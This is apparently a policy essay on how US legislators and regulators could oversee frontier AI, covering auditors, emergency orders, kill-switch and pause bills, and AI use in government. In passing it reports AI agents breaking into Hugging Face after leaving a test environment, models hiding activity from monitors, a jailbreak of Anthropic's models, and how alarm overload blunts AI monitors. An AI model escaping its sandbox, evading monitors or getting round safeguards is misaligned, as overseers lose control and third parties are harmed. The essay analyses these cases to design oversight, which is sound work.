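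California's other law, AB 1405, sets up a public register of AI auditors by January 2029, a year after the Illinois audits begin. From then on, only registered auditors may check whether an AI system complies with California law. CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) shows how legislators weakened the rules on auditors taking jobs with clients. An earlier draft barred auditors from working for a client for 12 months after finishing its audit. The final law only bars them from seeking or accepting such a job during the audit, so an auditor can join a company soon after approving it.

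### The Boeing 737 MAX as a test of the model

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has long let aircraft manufacturers do part of its certification work. Boeing employees with FAA authority checked much of the 737 MAX, including a new system that could automatically push the plane's nose down based on a reading from a single sensor. Faulty readings triggered the system on a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019, and the two crashes killed 346 people.

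The FAA had better access to Boeing than any government has to an AI company, but it still misunderstood MCAS, an automated flight-control system on the 737 MAX. During development, Boeing made MCAS much more powerful and extended its use to low speeds. The FAA officials deciding what pilots should learn did not know this, and they agreed to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual. Boeing later admitted that two of its pilots had deceived those officials. In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39% of respondents who did certification work said they had felt undue pressure.

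FRONTIER Act verifiers would avoid one of these weaknesses, because they would work for separate firms and a developer could not dismiss or promote them. But the bill would not stop a company from changing its product without telling the people who approved it. According to the summary from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, verifiers would have access "at any time", but the bill grants access "upon request". Verifiers, like the FAA officials, could not ask about a change they had never heard of. Developers should have to report major changes to a model, its safeguards or its internal use without being asked. Congress imposed a similar duty on aircraft manufacturers in 2020, after the crashes.

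There is still a good argument for delegation. In 2019 the head of the FAA estimated that doing all the delegated work itself would take the agency about 10,000 more employees and $1.8 billion, and American airlines had an excellent safety record under the system that failed with the Boeing 737 MAX. But decades of crash investigations had shown which checks mattered in aviation. AI verifiers would start without that knowledge, so the government should delegate less to them at first and repeat more of their work.

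It could also stop developers from choosing their verifiers. In the Indian state of Gujarat, economists tested this with the private auditors who measure factory pollution. Some factories hired their own auditors as usual. For others, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a common fund and rechecked some of their readings. The assigned auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the pollution limit, and the factories then polluted less. A levy on frontier developers could pay for a similar fund. Random assignment would be less useful with only a handful of qualified verifiers, but an official could still choose the verifier and replace it every few years.

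### The White House Accord and evaluators inside companies

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a voluntary agreement, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) reproduces much of its wording. Each company promises to monitor its models during training and deployment, including for unintended hacking. An internal team and an independent outside auditor or evaluator will each check that this monitoring works, and a committee of independent directors will receive the reports.

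These are sensible controls, and proper monitoring during training might have caught the Medicare breach in June. But the accord creates no new regulatory requirements (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*), and Trump called it only "morally binding". Business Standard's *US AI accord* adds that the accord names no common auditor or testing method. Each company can therefore pick its own auditor and agree on an easy test. The commitments include no fines, and companies don't have to send the findings to a regulator or the public. The public might not find out if a company dropped its outside auditor.

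The Federal Trade Commission can act against companies that deceive consumers, and a broken public promise can count as deception. But the accord's promises are so general that a breach would be hard to prove, and the president now controls the commission. The signatories acknowledge that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations". Congress could do this by copying the four layers into a statute and adding deadlines, a government recipient for the reports, and penalties.

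Evaluators who work inside a company with access to its systems could see more than a yearly auditor. They can watch how staff respond to a warning and ask about a model months before release. Bank supervisors in several countries have worked inside banks for years. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for such evaluators at AI companies in his September essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. Anthropic committed to accepting outside evaluators whatever its competitors did, and Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would match the commitment.

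The pledges leave the companies in control. A company can choose a friendly evaluator, keep it away from the most sensitive project, decide what it publishes, or end the contract after a critical report. Evaluators who spend every day with the same engineers may also come to share their assumptions, as has happened with bank supervisors. A statute could let a regulator appoint the evaluators, rotate them every year or two, and forbid the company to remove them without the regulator's consent. It should also let evaluators report a serious danger directly to the regulator, whatever their confidentiality agreement says.

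### Whistleblowers and the right to go to court

An employee may be the only person willing to reveal what a company has hidden from its auditors. The FRONTIER Act would create a confidential channel for members of the public, including employees, to report incidents to the Under Secretary. The June draft also protected employees whom the company dismissed after they reported, but the sponsors left that protection out of the July text.

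Illinois forbids retaliation only against employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. A programmer on another team who found evidence of a break-in would probably have no protection. Large developers must also provide an anonymous way to report concerns internally and send whoever reported a concern monthly updates on the investigation. California's AB 1405 adds protection for people who work for AI auditors, who may see their firm soften its findings to keep a client.

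The whistleblower bill that Asterisk praised for surviving a hostile administration would cover AI workers more widely. The Labor Department could investigate a worker's complaint of retaliation and order the company to reinstate them. A worker who still had no final decision 180 days after complaining could sue, and the judge would consider the case afresh, without deferring to the department.

American law has given employees of listed companies the same right since 2002, after the accounting frauds at Enron and WorldCom. A lawsuit can also make information public, because the employee's lawyers can demand internal documents and question managers under oath. AI companies could prevent this by having staff agree in advance to private arbitration, so the bill makes such agreements unenforceable for these claims.

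Speaking out is still risky for employees who have a right to sue. Cases can last years, and a foreign engineer who loses a job may also lose the right to stay in the country. The threat of losing money can be a stronger deterrent. Until May 2024, OpenAI's exit agreements included terms under which departing staff could lose shares they had already earned if they criticised the company. The law should ban such terms and let employees give trade secrets to a regulator or a legislative committee in confidence.

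Whistleblowers can also be wrong, and some have a grudge. Officials should treat a complaint as a reason to look at the logs and question the people involved. An employee who reasonably believed the complaint was true should stay protected even if the investigation finds nothing. Otherwise, only people with complete proof would come forward, and employees seldom have it.

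## Setting emergency powers and their limits

On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to stop every foreign national from using its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic could not tell which users were foreign, so within hours it withdrew both models for everyone. Congress had not voted on the order. The department had sent it as a confidential letter, which Bloomberg published four days later. The department cancelled the order on 30 June.

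Governments sometimes need to stop an AI model before a legislature can pass a law. An AI agent can break into a computer network in hours, and nobody can recall a model once people have copied its weights. Even an uncontroversial law usually takes months. If a new model turned out to be far more dangerous than its predecessors, an official would have to stop it first and persuade the legislature afterwards. But an official who can stop any model can also punish a company that has quarrelled with the government, or keep a restriction in place after the danger has passed. The legislature therefore has to decide before an emergency what the official must prove, when an order to stop a model ends and who can end it sooner.

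### The export controls of June 2026

The Commerce Department can confidentially tell a single company that it now needs a licence to export something. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* explains that the department had often used these "is informed" letters to block sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, but had never sent one as broad as the Anthropic directive. According to Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, the letter cited a regulation about military-intelligence users in certain countries, including China and Russia, yet it applied to foreigners of every nationality. It also cited a statute that allows "interim controls" on emerging technology.

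The main legal doubt is whether using a model counts as exporting it. Export rules treat the release of controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export to that person's home country. But someone who sends Fable a question receives an answer, not the model's weights or code. In 2016 the department said that potential access to a technology was not a release. The department could reply that a foreign company can ask a model millions of questions and train a copy on the answers. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) finds the department's authority plausible, but clearer for the weights than for ordinary remote use. In January the House had passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests many members thought existing law did not cover it.

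The two sides also disagreed about the danger. Amazon, an investor in Anthropic, had reportedly found a jailbreak, a way around the safeguards that stop a model from helping with harmful requests. David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI adviser, said the jailbreak could make a cyber weapon work. Anthropic said it was narrow and exposed a few minor weaknesses. The company also said the government had known about these weaknesses before the release and that other companies' models shared them. Anthropic refused to withdraw the models voluntarily. A senior official blamed the company's "recklessness" for the export controls that followed, according to Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*.

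Even people who wanted more oversight objected to how the government had acted. Transformer's *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer* points out that ten days earlier the White House had chosen a voluntary system for reviewing models before release. CEPA adds that the US and UK governments had both reviewed Fable before its launch. According to S&P Global (2026), Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the export control bureau, told a House committee in July that no other department had formally reviewed the letter and that the law did not require such a review. Anthropic was also fighting the Pentagon in court, and the government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with similar abilities. None of this proves retaliation, but the government could not easily disprove it because it had acted through a secret letter to one company.

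The controls ended through private negotiation. *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026) reports that officials first demanded a guarantee that nobody could get around the safeguards on any of Anthropic's frontier models, which security experts thought might be impossible. On 26 June the department let about 100 American companies, agencies and laboratories use Mythos again. Four days later, after Anthropic had blocked the jailbreak, the department lifted the remaining controls but reserved the right to reconsider. By then the White House had persuaded OpenAI, simply by asking, to limit its new GPT-5.6 models to approved customers. Kessler told the committee that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal".

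Congress had few ways to respond. Four House members from both parties wrote to ask for the legal basis, and Kessler appeared at the July budget hearing, after the controls had ended. Congress's fast procedure for cancelling agency rules does not cover an order to a single company. Export control law exempts the department's decisions from most ordinary court review, so a company that sues has to argue that the department exceeded its powers or violated the Constitution. Legion LegalTech, a law firm's software supplier, sued on 23 June because its developers in Canada had lost access, but the department withdrew the controls a week later.

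Congress could amend the export statute to require that committees receive each of these letters within three days, and that a letter restricting access to a model expire after 30 days unless the department publishes a rule that applies to every company. It could also create a separate power for dangerous models, as War on the Rocks recommends, and stop officials from using export law instead.

### How a FRONTIER Act emergency order works

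The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict a company's development, deployment or internal use of a frontier model if the model presented an "imminent catastrophic risk". The Secretary could limit an order to certain users or uses, and would have to consult the new Under Secretary for AI Security but would not need that official's agreement.

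The Secretary would begin with a provisional order, based on a preliminary judgement that the risk exists. Before it was issued, the company would get a warning and a chance to fix the problem, unless the Secretary explained in writing why there was no time. The order would take effect when the company received it and last at most 45 days. The Secretary could not then issue another provisional order for the same activity unless the facts had materially changed.

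The company would have ten days to request a hearing, and the Secretary would have 30 days from the request to decide. The Secretary would have to show the company all the information behind the order and would bear the burden of proving that "adequate evidence" supported it. But the Secretary, or an officer the Secretary chose, would also run the hearing.

To keep the restriction in place, the Secretary would have to issue a final order before the provisional one ended. The final order would need a written finding of imminent catastrophic risk, with the facts and reasons, and would last 90 days. The Secretary could renew it any number of times, for up to 90 days each, but each renewal would need a fresh finding based on the facts at that time. The Secretary would have to cancel the order early if the company met the conditions stated in it or the danger passed.

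The company could challenge a final order in the federal district court in Washington, D.C. At this stage the company would have to prove that the order was arbitrary or otherwise unlawful, since a judge could overturn it only on those grounds. Four congressional committees would receive a copy of every order and renewal within three days, and a report on the use of the power at least every six months. The committees could not cancel an order.

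This is a large improvement on the June letter, but the bill delays court review too long. Until a final order replaced a provisional one, a judge could review the provisional order only on constitutional grounds. Even if the company requested a hearing the day after receiving the provisional order, the Secretary could take until day 38 to issue the final one. By comparison, Anthropic's models were unavailable for 18 days. If the Secretary let a provisional order lapse instead, no court could ever review the evidence for it. Congress could fix this by letting a judge with security clearance review the evidence within a week, while the order stayed in force.

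The definition of "imminent" is also too vague. The office of Rep. Lori Trahan summarises the term as a "present or impending" catastrophic risk. Under the bill, a catastrophic risk is only a foreseeable chance of disaster, so a model could present the risk today even if the disaster was unlikely to happen for years. A secretary could use that reading to stop almost any powerful model, while a cautious judge might allow an order only when an attack was about to begin. The statute should specify how soon the harm must be expected, or at least require the Secretary to estimate in the finding when it would occur.

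Some of the bill's supporters worry more that the government would act too late. *Congress Moves at Tech Pace* notes that companies would have to report some incidents that caused no harm, but the government could act only on large dangers. Fathom asked for powers to make companies correct weaknesses earlier. A power to order a specific flaw fixed within 30 days, with each order open to immediate challenge in court, would meet that need and make officials less likely to call an ordinary flaw an emergency.

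The bill would make these orders the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. This might not prevent a repeat of June's export controls. When Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick withdrew them, he referred to "diversion risks", as quoted in Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. In export law, diversion means that goods or technology reach an unauthorised user. A future secretary could give diversion as the reason for new controls and argue that the clause did not apply. The clause would be even less effective against informal requests, since a company that agrees to one is unlikely to sue.

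### The AI Kill Switch Act

In June, Anthropic had to shut out Americans because it could not shut out only foreigners. A second bill from the U.S. House of Representatives, the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), deals with that kind of technical problem. Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced it on 23 July, the same day as the FRONTIER Act. It would require large AI companies to be able to stop a model, cut off particular users or shut the whole system down. When writing the rules, the Department of Homeland Security would also have to consider milder steps, such as slowing a model or moving essential services to an earlier version, which would be useful if a hospital or power company depended on the model.

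The Secretary of Homeland Security could order a shutdown after a "covered incident", which includes a model killing at least ten people, causing $100 million in damage, hiding what it is doing from its monitors, or pursuing a goal that nobody intended. The last criterion could cover many ordinary malfunctions. However, the Secretary could act only after an incident had happened, not on a test result showing that a model was about to become dangerous. The bill also excludes events during structured testing. OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face after leaving a test environment, so OpenAI could argue that the exclusion applied.

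An order under this bill would have no end date. The company could ask the Secretary to reconsider within 48 hours, and no answer within five days would count as a refusal. But the company could also go straight to a federal appeals court, which the FRONTIER Act would not allow. The better design would combine that access to a court with the FRONTIER Act's expiry dates.

Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI* (2026) reports concerns that the bill was a hasty reaction to the Hugging Face break-in. The bill's draft is dated 13 July, before OpenAI disclosed its part in the attack, so that criticism is probably unfair. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, makes a better one. He doubts that the government could use the power quickly enough to stop an intrusion, and expects companies to do only what the rules require instead of competing on safety. His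 point about speed is strong for an attack that lasts a few hours, when the company's own engineers will have to act, but weaker for a model that keeps causing harm for weeks while its developer insists that nothing is wrong.

### A pause until new rules exist

Under the FRONTIER Act, development continues until an official finds an emergency. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, proposed by Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, would instead stop advanced AI development until a new department is operating and has set rules and a process for reviewing models. It would also permanently ban AI that matches or exceeds human abilities "across a broad range of domains or tasks", a definition that arguably covers some models already on sale.

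| | FRONTIER Act order | AI Kill Switch Act order | Sanders-Casar pause |
|---|---|---|---|
| What starts it | An imminent catastrophic risk | An incident that has already happened | The law taking effect |
| Who decides | Secretary of Commerce | Secretary of Homeland Security | Congress |
| What stops | One company's model | One company's model | All advanced AI development |
| When it ends | After 45 days, then every 90 days unless renewed | No fixed date | When the new department has made its rules |

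The best argument for a pause is that companies cannot easily slow down alone. Sen. Bernie Sanders' *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act* quotes Dario Amodei as "absolutely in favor of trying" to slow development if other countries did the same, and says that Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, would support a pause on similar terms. A law could at least bind every American company at once. A government can also lift an unnecessary pause, but may be unable to undo a dangerous release. Companies would want the safety rules finished quickly, since they could not resume work without them.

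However, an American law would not stop developers in China. The bill would direct the government to seek international agreements, but the American pause would not depend on reaching them. If the pause lasted two years and the time horizon of foreign models kept doubling every four months, the recent rate, it would grow 64-fold. Foreign developers would probably progress more slowly without new American models to learn from, but they could still overtake the United States. Companies could also keep buying chips during the pause and train much larger models as soon as it ended, causing the kind of sudden jump that emergency powers are meant to address. Some safety research would also stop, because researchers need advanced models to study.

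Who ends the pause matters as much as whether it begins. If the pause ends when the department adopts rules, the president could end it early by having the department adopt weak ones, or prolong it by having the department never finish them. MeriTalk instead describes a pause that lasts until Congress sets the rules. Forty-one senators could then prolong the pause by blocking the law, as long as the Senate keeps its 60-vote requirement for most bills.

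A shorter pause tied to a signpost would avoid some of these problems. Congress could pass a law in advance that stops development for six months if, for example, independent testers confirm that AI can automate most AI research. The pause would end automatically unless Congress voted to extend it. This would not solve the problem of foreign competition, but a six-month pause would do much less harm than an indefinite one, and it would give members time to act on evidence they do not have today.

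### Why Congress rarely ends an emergency

Congress passed the National Emergencies Act in 1976 after senators discovered that four declared emergencies were still in force, the oldest from 1933. Declaring an emergency under the act gives the president access to more than 100 special powers in other laws. The declaration expires after a year, but the president can renew it by giving notice. Presidents have renewed an emergency over Iran, declared in 1979, for more than four decades.

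The National Emergencies Act originally let Congress end an emergency without the president's signature. The Supreme Court's decision in *Chadha* ruled that out, so Congress now has to pass a resolution that the president can veto. In 2019 both chambers voted to end President Trump's emergency on the Mexican border, and he vetoed the resolution. The House then voted 248 to 181 to override the veto, 38 votes short of the two-thirds it needed. Members have little reason to force a vote they will probably lose, especially if they could be blamed for a later disaster. The act also requires each chamber to consider every six months whether an emergency should end, but for more than forty years after it passed, neither chamber voted to end one.

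Export controls depended on such an emergency for 17 years. When the main export statute lapsed in 2001, President George W. Bush declared an emergency to keep the regulations in force, and Congress did not pass a permanent replacement until 2018. The regulations that the department used against Anthropic remained in effect during that period because successive presidents renewed the emergency every year.

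Under the FRONTIER Act, one official could renew an order indefinitely, while Congress could end it against the president's wishes only with a two-thirds vote in each chamber. The National Emergencies Act would not cover these orders, but it has a similar weakness.

### One order under two sets of rules

Bruce Ackerman, a constitutional lawyer at Yale University, proposed a different rule for terrorist emergencies in *The Emergency Constitution* (2004). The executive could act alone for about a week, and then a majority of the legislature would have to approve the emergency for two or three months. The first two-month extension after that would need 60% of the vote, the second 70%, and every later one 80%. Ackerman expected frightened legislators to approve almost anything just after an attack, so he made approval harder as the fear faded. He also wanted opposition parties to hold a majority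 on the committees overseeing the emergency.

Suppose the Secretary of Commerce stops a model on day 0, and the company requests a hearing on the last possible day. The table assumes that each approval comes at its deadline, that every member votes, and that each of Ackerman's extensions lasts 60 days.

| Day | FRONTIER Act | Ackerman's rules |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The Secretary issues a provisional order | The Secretary issues an order |
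| 3 | Four committees have received a copy | No approval needed yet |
| 7 | No approval needed | 218 representatives and 51 senators must agree |
| 10 | The company requests a hearing | Order continues |
| 40 | The Secretary decides the hearing | Order continues |
| 45 | The Secretary issues a final order; the company can sue | Order continues |
| 67 | No approval needed | 261 representatives and 60 senators must agree |
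| 127 | No approval needed | 305 representatives and 70 senators must agree |
| 135 | The Secretary makes a fresh finding and renews | Order continues |
| 187 | No approval needed | 348 representatives and 80 senators must agree |
| 225 and 315 | The Secretary makes a fresh finding and renews | 80% must also agree on days 247 and 307 |

After a year, one official would have approved the FRONTIER order five times. Under Ackerman's rules, Congress would have voted six times, and the last three votes would have needed support from most members of both parties.

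The difference would be especially large in January 2027, when Democrats will control both chambers while a Republican is president. They could end an order after a week under Ackerman's rules by refusing to approve it, but under the FRONTIER Act they would need 290 representatives and 67 senators to override a veto.

Ackerman's rules fit AI less well than terrorism in one respect. Public fear may fade after an attack, but a model that can help someone build a biological weapon will be just as capable on day 187. By then, its developer could get it back on the market by persuading only 21 senators. Congress could also let an order lapse by accident, as it did with chemical plant inspections in 2023. A sensible version would guarantee a vote in both chambers by a fixed day, require a simple majority the first time and 60% later, and use the extra months for an ordinary licensing decision.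 A regulator that then proved in court that the model was dangerous could keep it off the market without an emergency order.

The supermajorities would also be hard to enforce in the United States. Each chamber of Congress makes its own rules and can change them by majority vote, and a later Congress can repeal an earlier statute. South Africa put a similar system in its constitution. A state of emergency there lasts 21 days unless a majority of the National Assembly extends it, and later extensions need 60%. In 2020, the government responded to Covid-19 by declaring a "state of disaster" under an ordinary statute instead, and a minister renewed it monthly for two years. Strict limits on one emergency power will not restrain a government that can use a looser one, so an AI law would need to stop the government from using other powers, including export controls, to avoid its limits.

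## Using AI inside legislatures and regulators

The main argument for using AI inside legislatures and regulators is that officials who work by hand will see a shrinking share of what they oversee as companies use AI to run, monitor and document their models. OpenAI needed thousands of specialised processors to search its own logs for break-ins by its agents, and no regulator could check that work by reading the logs. The argument applies to ordinary regulation too. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (Caputo 2026) describes an American air pollution rule that took three years to change one number and drew 700,000 public comments. Reading them at two minutes each would occupy about 13 people for a year.

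The argument is weaker than these figures make it seem. Most comments on major rules are copies of form letters, and a regulator can learn a lot from a well-chosen sample, as tax inspectors do. Relying on AI also adds a link to the chain of delegation, and the overseer often buys the AI from a company it is supposed to oversee. Whether this is acceptable depends on how much judgement the overseer hands to the AI.

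### From searching to deciding

| Use | What the AI settles | What staff can still check |
|---|---|---|
| Searching and summarising | Which facts staff see first | The original documents |
| Drafting | The first wording, and which options to leave out | Every line, if they have time |
| Monitoring companies | Which events get attention | The alarms, but not what the AI missed |
| Recommending decisions | The likely outcome of each case | The reasons, case by case |
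| Deciding | The outcome | A sample, and the cases people appeal |

Legislators already use AI to draft laws. In 2023 a Brazilian city council passed the first law written entirely by AI, an ordinance about stolen water meters, according to *Are We Ready to Be Governed by Artificial Intelligence?* (Schneier and Sanders, 2025). The councillor who proposed it did not tell his colleagues that ChatGPT had written it until after they had passed it. Voters could still hold the councillors responsible, because the councillors had the text and voted for it, though they might have read it more carefully had they known.

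Officials who use AI for monitoring delegate more judgement to it than they may realise. Suppose an AI monitor reads a million records of agents at work, ten of which contain a break-in. If it catches 90% of the break-ins and wrongly flags 1% of the harmless records, it will raise about 10,000 alarms, of which nine are real. Twenty officials who each check 25 alarms a day would need four weeks to get through them. They will probably make the monitor less sensitive, which means deciding how many real break-ins to miss. A regulator should also avoid using a developer's own model to examine that developer.

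When AI recommends decisions, the most important choice may be what the contract pays the supplier to do. Schneier and Sanders describe a new US Medicare programme that pays suppliers for using AI to reject treatment requests judged wasteful. They note that officials could use the same technology to approve necessary treatment faster.

Full automation spreads mistakes quickly. Australia's Robodebt scheme, which used a simple formula and no AI, calculated welfare debts between 2015 and 2019 by averaging people's yearly income across fortnights. This produced wrong debts for many people with irregular work, and the government later agreed to refund about 470,000 debts. Caputo argues that automation can also spread corrections, because a court that orders one central system corrected improves every later case, while overturning one official's decision changes little.

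Whether AI is suitable depends on the subject as well as the type of use. Caputo thinks it is best suited to large numbers of cases with clear criteria, such as benefit claims, less suited to technical rules, and most dangerous where the answer depends on values. Letting AI renew fishing licences without supervision may be safer than letting it summarise the arguments about a surveillance law.

### What the trials found

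The Congressional Research Service (CRS) writes summaries of bills and has a backlog. FedScoop's *CRS tried to use AI* reports that the agency tested six models over two years on about 1,000 bills. Less than 3% of the results met its standards for accuracy, coherence, relevance and objectivity.

This is a poor result, but it is weak evidence about the models of late 2026. Over two years, developers replaced their leading models several times, so some of the results came from models that few people would now choose. The 3% average also hides any improvement between models. If six models each wrote the same number of summaries, five could have failed every time while the newest succeeded 18% of the time. The average also doesn't show how much correction the failures needed. A draft that an analyst could fix in five minutes would have counted as a failure even if it saved time.

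Even an 18% success rate would be far too low for the service to publish summaries unchecked. Bills are hard to summarise because many consist of instructions to replace words in older laws, so a model must also find and understand those laws. The service's director, Karen Donfried, asked Congress for $1.6 million a year for specialised, confidential models and five data scientists and developers. In fiscal 2027 the service plans to test five commercial products, including ChatGPT and Claude. It should publish each product's results separately, along with the editing time and the scores that staff-written summaries get in blind review.

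British trials have been more favourable. In late 2024 the UK government gave 20,000 officials Copilot, Microsoft's AI assistant for office software, for three months. In results published in 2025, they reported saving an average of 26 minutes a day. But people are poor judges of how much time a tool saves them, and the trial had no comparison group.

The Department for Business and Trade tested the same product more carefully, with 1,000 licences, and compared users with non-users on some tasks. Copilot users summarised reports faster and better than non-users, but analysed spreadsheets more slowly and less accurately. The department found no good evidence that the time saved had made it more productive.

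The best result came from Consult, a tool built by the government's AI team. In 2025 it sorted more than 2,000 responses to a Scottish Government consultation on cosmetic procedures into themes. Officials checked its work and found nearly the same themes themselves. The team that built the tool also reported the result, so an outside evaluation would be more convincing. Sorting comments also tolerates more error than summarizing a bill. If the tool misfiles 20 of the 400 comments on a theme, officials will still notice the theme, but one wrong clause in a bill summary can mislead everyone who relies on it.

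### Using AI to scrutinise agencies

Caputo proposes using AI to make government easier to oversee. Agencies need expertise to deal with complicated technology, but the more expert they become, the harder it is for judges, legislators and the public to follow their reasoning. Overseers have therefore tended to check whether an agency followed the right procedure instead of whether it made a good decision. Agencies respond by writing longer documents to protect themselves in court, and these are even harder to follow.

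Under his proposal, Congress would have a tool containing every major rule and the evidence behind it. Staff could ask which assumptions determine a cost estimate, or which alternatives the agency rejected. The tool could also warn members when an agency interprets a statute more broadly than before, so they could respond before the question reached a court. Congress's support agencies, such as the Government Accountability Office (GAO), could build it.

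Disclosing the assumptions behind an AI system's analysis would be most useful for exposing value judgements. Suppose a rule costs $4 billion now and will save 1,000 lives in twenty years, and the agency values each life at $10 million. At a discount rate of 3% a year, those lives are worth $5.5 billion today and the rule passes a cost-benefit test, but at 7% they are worth $2.6 billion and it fails. The choice of rate is partly a judgement about how much today's citizens owe to later ones. An AI system that reported only that "benefits exceed costs" would conceal that judgement, which Caputo calls "values laundering". The danger would be greater under the FRONTIER Act, which would have officials weigh a model's benefits against the risk of catastrophe with little evidence about either.

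The tool could mislead members as well. Caputo acknowledges that an agency could design a chatbot to favour its own proposal, and he would require it to present credible alternatives with the strongest arguments for them. Congress would be safer still with a tool that no agency controls. Staff would also have to check the tool's answers against the documents, since AI can invent a plausible but false reason for a decision.

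When an agency uses AI to make rules or decide cases, Caputo would require it to keep a record of what the system does, how well it performs for different groups, every change to it and who is responsible. A large change in the system's results would count as a change in the rule and require public notice. If independent auditors had checked the system properly, courts would presume that the technical side of the agency's decision was reasonable.

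That presumption makes the choice of auditor important. Caputo suggests the agencies' own audit units, the GAO, inspectors general and the Commerce Department's testing centre. The president controls the Commerce Department, and he dismissed about 17 inspectors general in January 2025. The GAO is the best choice of the four because he cannot remove its head. Even a good audit can show only that a system does what officials intended, so elected members still have to decide whether the policy is right.

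The query tool passes the test of whether an elected person can be held responsible, because members would still hold the hearings and cast the votes. It might even make members easier to hold responsible, since one who could have found a problem in an afternoon has less excuse for missing it. Caputo accepts, though, that AI cannot make legislators oversee an agency if they don't want to.

### AI representatives

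A more radical idea is to let AI represent citizens directly. *Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025) proposes this as one answer to the pacing problem: "democratic agents" would negotiate limits on infrastructure in real time.

Such an agent would need to know what people value and why. Edelman and colleagues think a list of preferences is not enough, because it doesn't distinguish an addiction or a passing mood from a considered belief. The list can show that one group ranks free speech above moderating harmful posts, but not the group's reasons, which an agent would need in order to argue. The researchers propose "thick models of value", which would record those reasons and separate lasting values from impulses. They say these models are still mostly theoretical, with few working examples.

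Suppose a heatwave leaves a region short of electricity, and AI systems acting for factories, data centres and hospitals bid for power every minute. A parliament could not vote on each allocation. AI representatives could bargain on residents' behalf, using values the residents had recorded earlier, which would give them some influence over decisions that companies' systems might otherwise make without them.

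But if the bargain cut off power to a suburb and someone died, voters would have nobody to remove from office. The minister could blame the system, and the company that built it could say that it had followed the residents' values. In *Governing Well in the Algorithmic Age*, Engin, Gordon and colleagues (2026) use the term "non-delegable core" for the part of government where this must not happen. They argue that a person must be answerable for any decision that exercises governing authority, however good the AI's decisions are. They also doubt that it is enough for a person to be formally present. A minister who approves 10,000 allocations an hour, for example, isn't really deciding any of them.

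People can remain responsible for what machines do quickly if an accountable body sets the rule first. American stock exchanges, for example, halt trading for 15 minutes if the main share index falls 7%, except near the end of the trading day. Regulators approved that figure in advance, and Congress can ask them to defend it. AI representatives would do more than apply a preset rule, because they would weigh interests that nobody had ranked.

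A parliament could reduce the difference by voting on an order of priority, such as hospitals before data centres, limiting how long any bargain lasts, and making a named minister defend the results. The AI would then carry out a policy for the minister. It would not be a representative in the usual sense, because voters could not replace it at an election. If one company trained all the agents, a flaw they shared could distort every negotiation.

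### The Defense Department and Anthropic

The US Defense Department began using Claude in March 2025, under a policy Anthropic had written for government customers. That September the department insisted that it be allowed "all lawful uses", according to Anthropic's court filing, as summarised in The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*. Anthropic says it dropped all its restrictions except those on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. The department held that private suppliers should not dictate how it used technology it had bought, according to Mondaq's *Federal Court Rules Government’s Anthropic Supply Chain Designation Was Unlawful Retaliation*.

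On 27 February 2026 President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced that he was directing his department to designate the company a supply-chain risk. The government had historically reserved that label for foreign adversaries. Anthropic stood to lose a contract worth up to $200 million and its business with other military contractors. The department made the designation under two statutes, so Anthropic sued in two courts.

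In August Rita Lin, a federal judge in California, ruled for Anthropic against the Department of Defense. She found that the department was free to choose another supplier but had punished the company for criticising it, according to MeriTalk's *Federal Judge Rules DOD Anthropic Supply Risk Designation Is Illegal*. The department had feared that Anthropic could secretly access models already installed in national security systems, but Lin found that it could not. Anthropic could have explained this if the department had given it a chance to respond.

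A month later an appeals court in Washington, D.C., upheld the designation under the other statute by two votes to one. The majority held that the department could reasonably fear that Anthropic might alter Claude to refuse military work. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports that the judges did not doubt the company's good intentions but considered them irrelevant. Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* quotes the dissent of Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson, who argued that the law did not treat a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" as this kind of risk.

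Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case in October, and the government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek (2026), *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse expects the court to agree to a rehearing because it has reversed panel rulings for the executive in three major cases since 2018 (Morse (2026), *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*). Until then, the department can keep removing Claude from its systems and bar contractors from using it on department work.

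The fear that a model might refuse an order during an operation is a good reason to buy a different model, but a much weaker reason to call the supplier a security risk. Every leading developer trains its models to refuse some requests, so a rule that ignores a developer's reasons for doing so could apply to every leading developer.

### Who should set the limits

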